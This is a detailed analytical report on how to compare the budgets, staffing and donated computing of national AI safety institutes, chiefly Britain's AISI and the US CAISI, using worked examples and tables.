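Shared overheads can change a comparison considerably, as the invented country of Norland shows. Its institute spent 9 million crowns in its first year, and the neighbouring country's institute spent 12 million. Suppose Norland's institute is part of a ministry with 1,000 full-time-equivalent staff, which spends 50 million crowns a year on buildings, security, legal advice and personnel services. The institute has 34 of those staff, so its share of these costs is 3.4 percent, or 1.7 million crowns, which brings its full cost to 10.7 million. If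 the neighbour's 12 million already includes overheads, its institute spent 12 percent more than Norland's, not 33 percent more.

A share based on staff numbers may still be too low. An institute that tests whether models can help people build weapons needs secure rooms and staff with security clearances, which cost more than ordinary offices and staff. But the parent would have to pay for some of its buildings and lawyers even if the institute closed. An estimate of what the government would save by closing the institute should leave those costs out, but a comparison with an independent body should include them.

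Article 8 of the AI Office's founding decision covers staff and operations but does not mention buildings, security or legal services. Viola told a conference that the office would also work alongside DG Connect's supercomputing branch and its platform regulation teams, which had "plenty of experts in algorithms". An institute without access to such teams would have to hire its own specialists or pay consultants, so its budget would look larger for the same work.

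### When a table says "unclear"

CFG listed the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as "Unclear", and left South Korea out of its table because the government had not announced enough detail. These were fair decisions for a tracker to make in 2024, but they cause problems when someone charts or averages the figures. If two institutes have $10 million each and a third is unclear, the average of the known budgets is $10 million. Treating the third as zero lowers the average to $6.7 million and makes the country with the least clear records appear to spend the least.

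Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), so the closest thing to a budget is the IPA's accounts. Their total is far too high because it includes the agency's other work, but it also leaves out contributions from elsewhere, such as the time of part-time and loaned staff whose pay comes from other employers. CSIS noted that the institute had built on AI guidelines for business that Japan's economy ministry wrote before the institute existed. The ministry bore the cost of writing them, although they now form part of what the institute offers.

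**South Korea.** The institute's parent is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, whose accounts are again the nearest equivalent to a budget line. They cover research across electronics and telecommunications, so their total does not show what share goes to AI safety. If a ministry funds the institute through a research contract, that contract would be a much better source, because it should state an amount, a purpose and a period. It would still leave out any money the ministry gave directly to universities for related work.

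In May 2024, France's computer science institute, Inria, and its national measurement laboratory, LNE, announced a joint programme to evaluate general-purpose AI models. CFG listed the programme's work as developing new evaluations, providing the infrastructure to run them and organising a regular testing campaign. France later named a national institute, but it is a network of existing bodies, so no single parent body's accounts would contain all its costs. The closest documents are the members' separate accounts. Adding these together would include all of Inria's computer science and all of LNE's testing of other products, but omit any coordination costs paid by a ministry.

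For a network like the French one, the most practical approach is to ask each member how many full-time-equivalent staff it assigns to evaluating AI models, then multiply the total by a typical cost per person. If the members reported 20 in total, at €100,000 each, a tracker could enter "at least €2 million a year, staff only" instead of "unclear", and add computing and overhead costs when the members disclosed them.

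## What goes wrong when a multi-year total is read as a yearly budget?

Britain, Canada and Singapore have each stated how much funding their institute gets, but the sums cover different lengths of time. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* compares Australia's new institute, with $29.9 million over four years, to a British one with $120 million a year and a Canadian one with $50 million over five years. A reader who overlooks the periods would think that Australia spends about a quarter as much as Britain. If both figures are in Australian dollars, as they appear to be, Australia's yearly average is about a sixteenth of Britain's.

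Dividing each total by its years removes most of this error. Some remains, because governments seldom spend a total evenly and often revise it.

### The British figures in order

The first British sum was £100 million, which the government announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. CFG called it an initial investment, and also reported a promise to keep AISI's yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. The promise didn't state the yearly amount, so readers can easily assume it was £100 million, even though that sum wasn't given as a yearly figure.

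In April 2025, AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published its research budget for the fiscal year from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to AISI and called it "continued investment". Two months later, AISI was allocated £240 million in the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once.

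In October, DSIT (2025) set out the yearly split of the £240 million, with £60 million planned for AISI in each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That total does not include the £66 million for 2025/26. In September 2026, Mint reported AISI's yearly budget as about £66 million, which was the original plan for the previous fiscal year.

### How a cut can look like a boost

Civil Service World reported the £240 million under a headline about a £1.2 billion "boost" for DSIT, which was for digital services across government. Further down, the article listed AISI's money as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, with no yearly figure or comparison with the year before. Anyone who took the £240 million as a yearly budget and compared it with the £66 million from April would have thought that AISI's budget had more than tripled, when it was about to fall by 9 percent.

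Keeping AISI's budget at £66 million a year for four years would have cost £264 million, and raising it with inflation would have cost more. The table below assumes that prices rise by 2 percent a year, the Bank of England's target for consumer price inflation.

| Fiscal year | Planned budget | At 2025/26 prices | Change from 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | −11% |
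| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | −13% |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | −14% |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | −16% |

With 3 percent inflation, AISI's purchasing power would fall 19 percent by 2029/30. With 2 percent inflation, the government would have needed to provide about £277 million over the four years to maintain that purchasing power, £37 million more than it did.

DSIT planned for its total research budget to grow faster than inflation. Only two of the nine organisations and programmes in its October table were due to receive less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. They were AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes, and DSIT attributed the fall in the EU contribution partly to the winding down of a temporary guarantee scheme.

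#### Did the government keep its promise?

A smaller budget than in 2025/26 does not necessarily break the promise to hold funding at the 2024/25 level, because AISI may have had less in 2024/25. DSIT's research tables cannot confirm this. In February 2026, DSIT (2026) recorded no research spending on AISI for 2024/25 because AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the government had announced the institute in November 2023, and it was testing models well before April 2025. Most likely, AISI got its own line in the research budget in April 2025, and DSIT had recorded its earlier spending under other headings. The table therefore shows AISI's spending rising by 100 percent, from nothing, though actual spending may have changed much less.

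Two rough estimates suggest that AISI had about £50 million in 2024/25. CSIS got that figure from its own sources in 2024, and £100 million spread over the two fiscal years before AISI had its own line gives the same yearly amount. If that is right, £60 million a year is enough to keep the promise even after inflation, since £50 million in 2024/25 would need to grow to only about £55 million by 2029/30. But the phrase "continued investment" could mean that AISI already had about £66 million. On balance, the government probably kept its promise while cutting AISI's budget from one year to the next.

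### What the £60 million covers

DSIT cautions that its October table covers only research and development, so it would exclude the cost of any AISI staff whose work does not count as research. British budgets also class research as capital spending, alongside buildings and equipment, so AISI funding listed under capital can include researchers' pay.

The department also called its figures "a guide" that might not match actual spending. It wanted to be able to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and stop funding those that disappoint. In a footnote on AISI, it wrote that the money was for activity "to maintain current operations". This suggests that the settlement did not include money for a larger institute and that any expansion would need savings or new funds.

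DSIT used the flexibility within months, raising AISI's 2025/26 budget from £66 million to £69.0 million in February 2026 without explaining why. It then confirmed £60 million for 2026/27 in its main budget request to Parliament, describing this as a fall of £9.0 million, or 13 percent, "in line with the Spending Review settlement". The 13 percent is the difference between the end-of-year budget for 2025/26 and the opening budget for 2026/27. DSIT could raise the 2026/27 budget too before the year ends, so the 9 percent fall between the two opening budgets is the fairer measure.

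#### What AISI actually spent

The £69.0 million is still a budget rather than actual spending. The overview in DSIT's 2025/26 accounts, published in July 2026, divides £15.5 billion in spending among the broad headings under which Parliament votes money (DSIT, 2026). AISI has no heading of its own, and its spending probably falls under support for the "digital, broadcasting and media sectors", which came to £198 million and also covers broadband and other AI programmes.

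The overview does give separate figures for some other bodies, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another young organisation that DSIT funded. The agency had a research budget of £183.7 million for 2025/26, but its outturn was £152 million, about 17 percent less. A similar shortfall at AISI would have left its outturn at about £57 million. There is no particular reason to think that AISI underspent by as much, but a comparison that relies on the £69.0 million should allow for the possibility.

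### What changed in 2026

AISI's accounts will soon be harder to follow. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in the summer of 2026, although AISI's website still described the institute as part of that department afterwards. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, parliamentary secretary Ruth Anderson told peers that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. She confirmed that UK Research and Innovation, the main research funding body, would keep its £9.22 billion. When a peer asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum, she pointed to the appointment of a dedicated AI minister.

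The new parent may also treat AISI's overheads differently, so someone who compares 2025/26 with 2027/28 will need to check what each department included.

The yearly effect of October's additional £120 million depends on how long the money is meant to last:

| If the £120m covers | Added per year | AISI's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120m | £180m |
| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40m | £100m |
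| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30m | £90m |

These figures are based on the assumption that AISI kept its £60 million a year after the move between departments. If it did, and it gets all of the new money by March 2030, it would have £360 million over the four years. That would more than reverse the cut, since AISI needed £277 million to keep pace with inflation.

### Canada's C$50 million

CSIS reported in 2024 that the Canadian pledge had no stated period, but the ministry responsible has since given one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in parliament, describes "an initial investment of $50 million over five years", an average of C$10 million a year. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, the safety institute's money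 was part of a C$2.4 billion AI package in the same budget. Quoting the whole package as safety funding would overstate that funding by a factor of 48.

The ministry's briefing does not divide the C$50 million by year, and an even split is unlikely. Canada's fiscal year starts on 1 April, and the government launched the institute in November 2024. If the five years began with 2024/25, more than half of the first year passed before the institute opened. The first research grants came in the second fiscal year. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) dates ten small grants to June 2025 and two larger research networks to November 2025.

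Australia's institute, for example, was to receive A$3.5 million in the year when Dudley-Nicholson wrote, while it was still recruiting. That was about 47 percent of its yearly average of about A$7.5 million. If Canada's institute also spent 47 percent of its yearly average in its first year, it used C$4.7 million and had about C$11.3 million for each of the other four years, assuming the government let it keep what it did not spend.

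The C$50 million also pays for more than the institute's own staff. The institute consists of a ministry office, which handles policy and international work, and two research streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, manages grants to outside researchers, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses. Neither briefing gives the amount for each part. If half the money went to outside researchers, for example, the office and the council would share about C$5 million a year.

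### Singapore's S$50 million

Singapore's figure is the hardest of the three to turn into a yearly budget. The Digital Trust Centre received the S$50 million as a set-up grant in 2022, and two years later CFG could not determine how much of it remained.

When a grant's period isn't stated, its annual value depends on the period the reader assumes. Over five years from June 2022, this grant would average S$10 million a year and last until mid-2027. Over three years, it would average S$16.7 million a year but run out in mid-2025, contributing nothing to the institute's 2026 budget. The annual average is useful only for years within the assumed period.

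The centre also spent some of the money before it became a safety institute. If it spent the money evenly over five years, it would have used about S$20 million by mid-2024, leaving S$30 million. That is an upper limit for AI safety work, because CFG found that the centre had a wider remit than most institutes and had to balance safety against promoting innovation.

Newer money may have replaced the grant. In February 2026 the member of parliament He Ting Ru asked the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), how it would divide more than S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030. She asked about the split between fundamental research, applied research and training, and did not mention the institute. One percent of S$1 billion is S$10 million, so even a small share could contribute more to the institute's current budget than what is left of the 2022 grant. Until the government publishes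 the institute's share, trackers should label the S$50 million as a founding grant and leave the current yearly budget blank.

### Converting a total into a comparable year

The same five steps work for any institute with a multi-year total. The British figures show how each one changes the result.

1. Divide the total by the number of years it covers. For AISI, £240 million over four years is £60 million a year.
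2. If the government has published a plan for each year, use the plan in place of the average. AISI's plan is flat, so nothing changes. For Australia, this step would replace A$7.5 million with A$3.5 million in the early year.
3. Match the fiscal years. Half of the American fiscal year 2026 fell in Britain's 2025/26 and half in 2026/27. Half of £69 million plus half of £60 million gives £64.5 million for AISI over the same twelve months.
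4. Adjust for inflation if the figures come from different years. AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 is worth £58.8 million at the previous year's prices.
5. Convert the currency last, using one set of rates for every year.

People often misapply the fourth step to old grants. If Singapore's centre spends S$10 million of its 2022 grant in 2026, that amount is already in 2026 prices, so it doesn't need adjusting for inflation since the government announced the grant. Inflation has reduced what the grant can buy, but comparing the S$10 million with other institutes' 2026 budgets already accounts for that.

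The order of the last two steps matters because exchange rates move for reasons unrelated to AI budgets. CFG converted Singapore's S$50 million to US$37 million, but at the average rate for 2025 the same sum was worth about US$38.5 million. If an analyst converted each year's budget at that year's rate, movements like this would look like changes in funding.

All conversions from here on use approximate average market rates for calendar year 2025: US$1.32 to the pound, $1.13 to the euro, $0.72 to the Canadian dollar, $0.77 to the Singapore dollar and $0.64 to the Australian dollar. The next table uses these rates for 2026/27. Canada, Singapore and Britain all start their fiscal years on 1 April, so the third step is not needed here.

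| | UK | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £240m | C$50m | S$50m |
| Years | 4 | 5 | 5 (assumed) |
| Average year | £60m | C$10m | S$10m |
| At 2025/26 prices, with 2% inflation | £58.8m | C$9.8m | S$9.8m |
| In US dollars | $78m | $7.1m | $7.5m |

Only the British column is based on a published plan for the year. Canada's figure would rise to about $8 million if its institute started as slowly as Australia's, and Singapore's could be zero if the grant has run out.

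Reading the totals as yearly budgets gives $317 million for the UK, $36 million for Canada and $38.5 million for Singapore. This changes the order of countries as well as the amounts. Canada would seem to spend more than three times CAISI's $11 million base for fiscal 2026, when its yearly figure of $7.1 million is about a third less than that base. The UK would seem to spend about nine times as much as Canada instead of eleven, because the UK total covers fewer years.

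### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

A *market exchange rate* is the price of one currency in another. *Purchasing power parity* (PPP) is the rate at which the same basket of goods and services would cost the same in both countries. The two rates differ because many things, such as rent and haircuts, are not traded across borders and are cheaper in some countries than in others. Average prices in Britain, Canada and Singapore are lower than in the United States, so converting at PPP gives all three budgets a larger dollar value than converting at market rates.

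At the market exchange rate, AISI's £60 million is $79 million before any adjustment for inflation. If average prices in Britain were 15 percent lower than in the US, converting at purchasing power parity (PPP) would raise that to $93 million, the amount needed in the US to buy what £60 million buys in Britain.

PPP is the better choice for local spending, such as offices, administrative staff and grants to domestic universities. It is the wrong choice for computing, because companies that rent out AI chips charge roughly the same price in London as in Washington. Market rates also suit payments abroad, such as the C$1 million that the Canadian institute pledged to a British research programme.

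Salaries for AI researchers are harder to classify. Most researchers live and pay rent locally, which is a reason to use PPP. But the institutes compete for them with companies that recruit internationally, and cheaper groceries in Britain do not make a Californian company's offer less attractive. A standard PPP rate reflects prices across the whole economy, so it would probably overstate how many such researchers AISI can hire. If wage data were available, an analyst could get a better estimate by dividing each institute's pay budget by the local cost of employing an experienced engineer.

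When a budget covers both goods bought at world prices and goods bought at local prices, each part should be converted at its own rate. If AISI spent half of its £60 million on computing at world prices and half on things with local prices, the first half would convert to $39.6 million at the market rate and the second to $46.6 million at the assumed PPP rate, or about $86 million in total. Governments rarely publish this split, so it makes sense to use market rates for the main comparison and give the PPP figure as a check. Neither rate is needed to measure an institute's burden on its own country's public finances, since its budget can be divided by total government spending in the same currency.

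## Who counts as an institute's staff?

Comparing staff instead of money avoids the problems of exchange rates and multi-year pledges, but staff figures are also hard to compare. Ministers, journalists and the British institute itself have given numbers from 14 to roughly 200 for the institute and the taskforce it grew out of. Some of that difference is due to growth, but much of it depends on whom they counted.

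### One team, several totals

In its second year, Norland's institute still has 38 employees, who count as 34 FTE. It has lent two full-time employees to the prime minister's office and still pays their salaries. Another 20 people who are not its employees do some of its work.

| Group | People | FTE at the institute | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who work at the institute | 36 | 32 | The institute |
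| Employees lent to the prime minister's office | 2 | 0 | The institute |
| Secondees, full-time | 6 | 6 | Their home employers, but the institute refunds the cost of two |
| Contractors, three days a week | 5 | 3 | A software company, which bills the institute |
| Fellows, one day a week | 5 | 1 | Their universities |
| Ministry lawyers and recruiters, a quarter of their time | 4 | 1 | The ministry |

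The institute has 38 people on its payroll, but 56 people do some work for it, and their combined time equals 43 full-time equivalents. If 24 of the 36 employees do research or engineering, the institute could report 24 technical staff, or 40 if it includes secondees, contractors and fellows. An official could therefore truthfully give figures ranging from 24 to 56, depending on the definition of staff.

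The figure of 43 is the best of these for judging how much work the institute can do, because it includes people on loan from other organisations and leaves out those who work elsewhere. The 34 FTE on the payroll is the right number to compare with the salary bill.

"Technical" has no standard meaning either. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a job titled *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. It offered a "technical allowance", though the engineer would protect AISI's computer systems, not test models. If AISI counts such engineers as technical staff, its technical headcount is larger than the number of people who evaluate AI.

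### Posts that are empty for part of the year

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, NIST asked for a $16.05 million increase for CAISI that would pay for 34 new posts, which it counted as only 25 FTE. NIST assumed the posts would be vacant for a quarter of the year's working time, since an agency can't fill every new job on the first day. American budget papers call this allowance *lapse*.

Lapse also lowers the cost of the first year. Salaries for the 34 posts add up to $4.95 million for a full year, but NIST asked for $3.71 million, plus $1.37 million for benefits. Salaries and benefits together account for about $5.1 million of the increase, or $203,000 per FTE. If the center kept all 34 posts filled throughout the following year, it would have nine more FTE and a salary bill $1.2 million higher without creating any new posts.

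The same thing happens in NIST's AI line as a whole, which has 93 posts in 2026 that NIST counts as 82 FTE. For 2027, before any expansion, NIST counts the same 93 posts as 86 FTE, because it paid for some of them for only part of 2026 and expects to pay for them for the full year in 2027. Someone comparing the two FTE figures might think NIST was planning to create four jobs.

In Britain, the gap between posts and working staff was wider at the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for government and shared a parent department with AISI. In summer 2024, a member of parliament asked for the unit's current and planned FTE. Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a republished copy of the exchange, gives the minister's answer as 70 agreed staff and 43 current FTE. A tracker that used the figure of 70 would have overstated the unit's working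 staff by 63 percent.

A headcount covers one day, while an FTE figure usually covers a year. CAISI's leadership in 2026 is an extreme example. Transformer reported that in April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. He would have counted as one person in a headcount that week, but as less than 0.02 FTE over the year. According to the Associated Press, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. A count of posts would include the director's post throughout these changes.

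### What the institutes publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has "100+ technical staff". It lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, without numbers, so its total must be higher. The page is undated, but it names Adam Beaumont as interim director, and Transformer reports that he was appointed in September 2025, so the figure is no older than that.

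The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had "roughly 100 employees". If AISI already had more than 100 technical staff by then, that figure was too low for the whole institute. It may have counted only technical staff.

Older British figures counted different groups of staff. In the second half of 2023 the government told Parliament that the taskforce which became AISI had 14 researchers. In February 2024 a minister, Saqib Bhatti, gave a figure of "roughly 200 officials", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but this included the department's AI policy directorate as well as the institute. Plotting 14, 200 and 100 as one series would make AISI appear to have grown fourteenfold within months and then lost half its staff. The technical figures give a more believable trend, from 14 researchers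 to "over 30" technical staff and then to more than 100.

| Figure | Whom it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Researchers in the taskforce that became AISI | Second half of 2023 | Parallel Parliament |
| Roughly 200 | Officials in the institute and the AI policy directorate | February 2024 | Parallel Parliament |
| Over 30 | AISI's technical staff | Undated, older wording | AI Security Institute |
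| 100+ | AISI's technical staff | Undated, September 2025 or later | AI Security Institute |
| Roughly 100 | AISI's employees | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| 93 posts, 82 FTE | NIST's whole AI line, including CAISI | Fiscal 2026, planned | NIST |
| 34 posts, 25 FTE | Additions requested for CAISI | Fiscal 2027, requested | NIST |
| Over 40 | Safety unit of the EU AI Office | 2026 | Virkkunen's reply |

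The "over 30" remained on AISI's website beside news from February 2026, so a reader could easily take it for a current number.

#### How many people work at CAISI?

NIST's budget request does not show how many of the 93 AI posts belong to CAISI. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described the center as one of three parts of its AI work. The other two are its Information Technology Laboratory, which develops measurement methods and standards, and work to bring AI tools into NIST's own offices. Counting all 93 posts as CAISI staff would therefore include many people who work elsewhere in the agency.

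The center's $11 million base for fiscal 2026 is about a fifth of the AI line, and the same share of the line's staff would be 18 posts, or 16 FTE. The center's staff can also be estimated from the planned expansion, which would cost $642,000 per FTE, including computing, contracts and everything else. At that rate, $11 million would support about 17 FTE.

Both estimates depend on CAISI spending most of its money on things other than pay. If it instead spent the whole $11 million on pay and benefits, at $203,000 per person, it could employ 54 people. The true figure is probably between 16 and 54, which is too wide a range for a ranking. Transformer's claim that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff does not narrow this range, because the article does not give either institute's headcount.

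#### Japan, France and Canada

The staff total for each of these three institutes depends on which employers the count includes. Some of the staff at Japan's institute are part-time or on loan, so its headcount overstates how much time people spend working for it. In France's network, a researcher who spends one day a week on evaluations is a full-time employee of Inria or another member, but would ideally count as 0.2 full-time equivalents (FTE) for the network.

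In Canada, a narrow count would cover only the ministry office. A wider count would add researchers at the National Research Council who work on the institute's projects, and perhaps the people at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research who manage its grants. The researchers who receive those grants are not staff by any ordinary definition, but a government that wanted a large headcount might include them.

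### People on loan

A secondee, called a detailee in American agencies, keeps a job with one employer while working for another. The home employer usually continues to pay the salary, and the two employers agree whether the host reimburses it.

Suppose a university researcher seconded to Norland's institute costs 200,000 crowns a year. If her university pays, the institute gets a year of her work and its actual spending does not change. If the institute reimburses the university, its spending rises by 200,000 crowns, but the payment may be recorded under outside services instead of salaries. An analyst who estimated the institute's staff from its salary bill would miss her in the first case and could miss her in the second.

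When a university lends a researcher to an institute, both will count her if the university includes everyone on its payroll and the institute includes everyone with a desk there, but neither will if the university leaves out people on loan and the institute includes only its own employees. Anyone adding up the AI safety staff of several public bodies needs to know which rule each one follows.

AISI takes secondees. Its job advertisement says that benefits may differ for people who join on secondment, but does not say how many there are or who pays them. The New York Times wrote that AISI's employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, which could describe both people on loan and people who left those employers permanently.

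AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. AISI and the prime minister's office could each reasonably include her in a headcount, but if she works standard hours, her time can add up to only one full-time equivalent across the two.

In the US, CAISI can draw on experts on other agencies' payrolls. It leads the TRAINS taskforce, which tests AI models for risks to national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a group of experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. If a weapons scientist from the Energy Department spends a month checking a model's answers, that month adds to CAISI's capacity but not to its payroll. AISI may get similar help from British agencies, so anyone comparing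 the two institutes would need to ask both about borrowed time before adjusting either figure.

When American agencies reimburse another employer for borrowed staff, they normally record the payment under "special personal services payments". NIST recorded nothing under that heading for its AI, quantum and biotechnology lines combined in fiscal 2025, and planned nothing for 2026 or 2027. Other agencies may have lent people for free, these programmes may have borrowed nobody, or NIST may have recorded the reimbursements elsewhere.

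The planned move of three senior CAISI officials to the White House would create the opposite problem. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the report that CNA relayed in October. If the Commerce Department kept paying them, its payroll could still include three people who no longer worked at the center full-time. Three people make a noticeable difference at an institute that may have only a few dozen staff.

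Reorganisations can cause the same errors on a larger scale. AISI is moving from its disbanded parent department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so its entire staff could appear in both bodies' figures for 2026, or in neither, depending on when each one counts.

### What the institutes pay

NIST's request lists a salary for each of the 34 new posts. Twenty-nine are for scientists, engineers and other specialists, at either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. The other five are for a program manager, an analyst and three support staff. The salaries are planning figures for each grade, so actual offers could differ.

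AISI's advertisement gives five levels of technical pay, from £65,000 to £145,000. The New York Times also gave £145,000 as the maximum for everyone except senior leaders. At the average 2025 exchange rate, NIST's two salaries fall within the third and fourth of AISI's levels:

| AISI level | Advertised pay | In US dollars | NIST salary in the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$99,000 | None |
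| Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $112,000–$125,000 | None |
| Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $139,000–$152,000 | $143,913 |
| Level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $165,000–$178,000 | $169,279 |
| Level 7 | £145,000 | $191,000 | None |

AISI's highest advertised pay is about 13 percent more than NIST's higher salary. But AISI also hires at two levels below any that NIST planned for its 29 new specialists, so its average pay could be above or below the average of about $153,000 for those NIST posts, depending on how many people AISI has at each level. Converting at purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates would raise AISI's pay relative to NIST's.

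Civil service pay scales would understate AISI's costs. An employee paid £145,000 receives a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395. An estimate based on headcount and base salaries would therefore leave out almost half of what AISI's best-paid engineers earn.

AISI's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of base salary, excluding the allowance, or about £21,600 for a person at the top level. That brings pay and pension to about £167,000, or $220,000. NIST's benefits add 37 percent to salaries, which would bring its $169,279 post to about $232,000. The American total includes payroll taxes and health insurance, while the British total leaves out the employer's payroll tax, so the full costs probably differ less than the salaries do.

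Recruitment can be harder for one institute than for another even when pay is similar. A CAISI vacancy for an AI research scientist required US citizenship, according to NIST. AISI's advertisement was open to any nationality, but the job needed a security clearance that normally requires five years in the UK. The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. If staff leave after a year or two, an institute will have vacancies more often, and it will have more posts than full-time-equivalent staff even when its budget is steady.

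### Why budget per head misleads

Dividing an institute's budget by its staff seems to show how well it pays people or how well it equips them. The planned CAISI expansion shows how much the answer depends on what goes into the sum:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits ÷ 25 FTE | $203,000 |
| Whole increase ÷ 34 posts | $472,000 |
| Whole increase ÷ 25 FTE | $642,000 |

AISI's website lists £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or up to £660,000 ($871,000) each, which makes AISI look better resourced per person than the American expansion. But the £66 million may also pay for the policy, operations and strategy teams, who are not counted in the 100. If those teams had 50 people, the figure would fall to £440,000 ($581,000), below the American one. Any grants to outside researchers included in the £66 million would also inflate the figure per person.

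Vacancies can make an institute that is struggling to recruit look well funded. Suppose Congress provided the whole $16.05 million for CAISI's expansion, but the center hired only half the people it planned, or 12.5 FTE. The expansion's budget per head would double to $1.28 million with no increase in funding. Counting free secondees as staff lowers the figure, because they add people without adding money.

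A high budget per head may also mean that an institute pays outsiders to do its work. In the planned expansion, NIST set aside $2.96 million for research contracts and $2.13 million for other services from outside government, a total of $5.1 million. Pay and benefits for the center's new staff come to the same amount. Some of the contract and services money may buy things other than labour, but anyone who tests models under those contracts would not be counted in the 34 posts or the 25 FTE.

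## How should donated computing, partners' money and grants passed on be counted?

Testing AI models takes a lot of computing, so an institute that gets computing free needs less cash for the same work. Testers repeat each task several times because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. A test with 200 tasks and 10 attempts at each would cost £10,000 if each attempt used £5 of computing, or £200,000 if the tasks were long and each attempt used £100. An institute without free computing would have to pay this again for every new model it tests.

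Norland's institute rents computing for 4 million crowns a year. If the neighbouring country's institute gets the same computing free on a national supercomputer, it can spend all of its 12 million crowns on other things. A fair comparison would add about 4 million to the neighbour's budget or leave computing out of both.

Donated computing is an *in-kind contribution*, something of value that an institute receives without paying for it. Budgets leave such contributions out, so they understate an institute's resources. Grants that an institute passes on can make its budget overstate them, because the budget can include money that other people spend.

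### AISI's access to British supercomputers

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing. That figure covers the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers for AI, and the government's programme for even larger machines. It is 25 times the institute's planned budget of £60 million a year, but it is the full cost of programmes shared with many other researchers.

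Some of that computing may not exist yet. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) included up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due to open in 2027. AISI doesn't break down the £1.5 billion, so it is unclear how much is for machines already running.

AISI's access to computing began with the taskforce that became the institute. In November 2023 the UK government promised the taskforce priority access to two new supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to *Technology Secretary announces investment boost making British AI supercomputing 30 times more*. The government put £300 million into the AIRR, including £225 million for Isambard-AI.

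Priority access puts an institute near the front of the queue but does not entitle it to a set amount of computing. In July 2025 DSIT went further and guaranteed AISI a dedicated share of the AIRR, which AISI can divide among its own projects. The guarantee does not specify the hours or the fraction of the machines AISI gets.

DSIT planned to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. If AISI kept the same share of the total, its free computing would grow twentyfold even if its cash budget stayed at £60 million a year.

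National supercomputers don't remove all of an institute's computing costs. Companies usually keep their unreleased models on their own servers, so an institute has to test them there. Time on Isambard-AI is more useful for AISI's own experiments and for models that anyone can download.

### What the computing hours are worth

A better estimate of AISI's benefit starts from the hours it uses. According to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), Isambard-AI has 5,444 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. A *GPU-hour* is one chip running for one hour. If every chip ran all year, the machine would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours.

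The cost of building the machine gives a low and a high price for each hour:

- **Low price:** if Isambard-AI lasts five years and is never idle, its £225 million cost works out at £45 million a year, or 94p per GPU-hour.
- **High price:** if it lasts three years and is idle half the time, it costs £75 million a year for half as many hours, or £3.15 per GPU-hour.

The lifetimes and idle time are assumptions. Both prices would be higher if the £225 million does not cover electricity and staff. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts total investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at about £350 million by 2030, a sixth more than the original £300 million. If Isambard-AI's cost rose in proportion, the low price would be £1.10.

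AISI's GPU-hours are not public, but the allocations available to other users give a sense of scale. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lets a project apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, over six or twelve months. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI Unit can get up to 1 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The table shows what AISI's computing would be worth if it received the most that one UKRI project can request, or a tenth of the whole machine.

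| AISI's assumed use in a year | Value at 94p an hour | Value at £3.15 an hour | Share of a £60m budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4m GPU-hours | £1.3m | £4.4m | 2% to 7% |
| 4.8m GPU-hours (a tenth of Isambard-AI) | £4.5m | £15.0m | 8% to 25% |

The highest value, £15 million, is a hundredth of the £1.5 billion that AISI advertises. But it is more than CAISI's entire $11 million base for fiscal 2026, so it can affect a comparison with another institute.

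A cloud company's rental price would also include electricity, staff and profit, so it could be higher than either price in the table. This would not change the conclusion much for the smaller amount of computing, because each of the 1.4 million hours would have to cost £43 for the total to match AISI's yearly budget.

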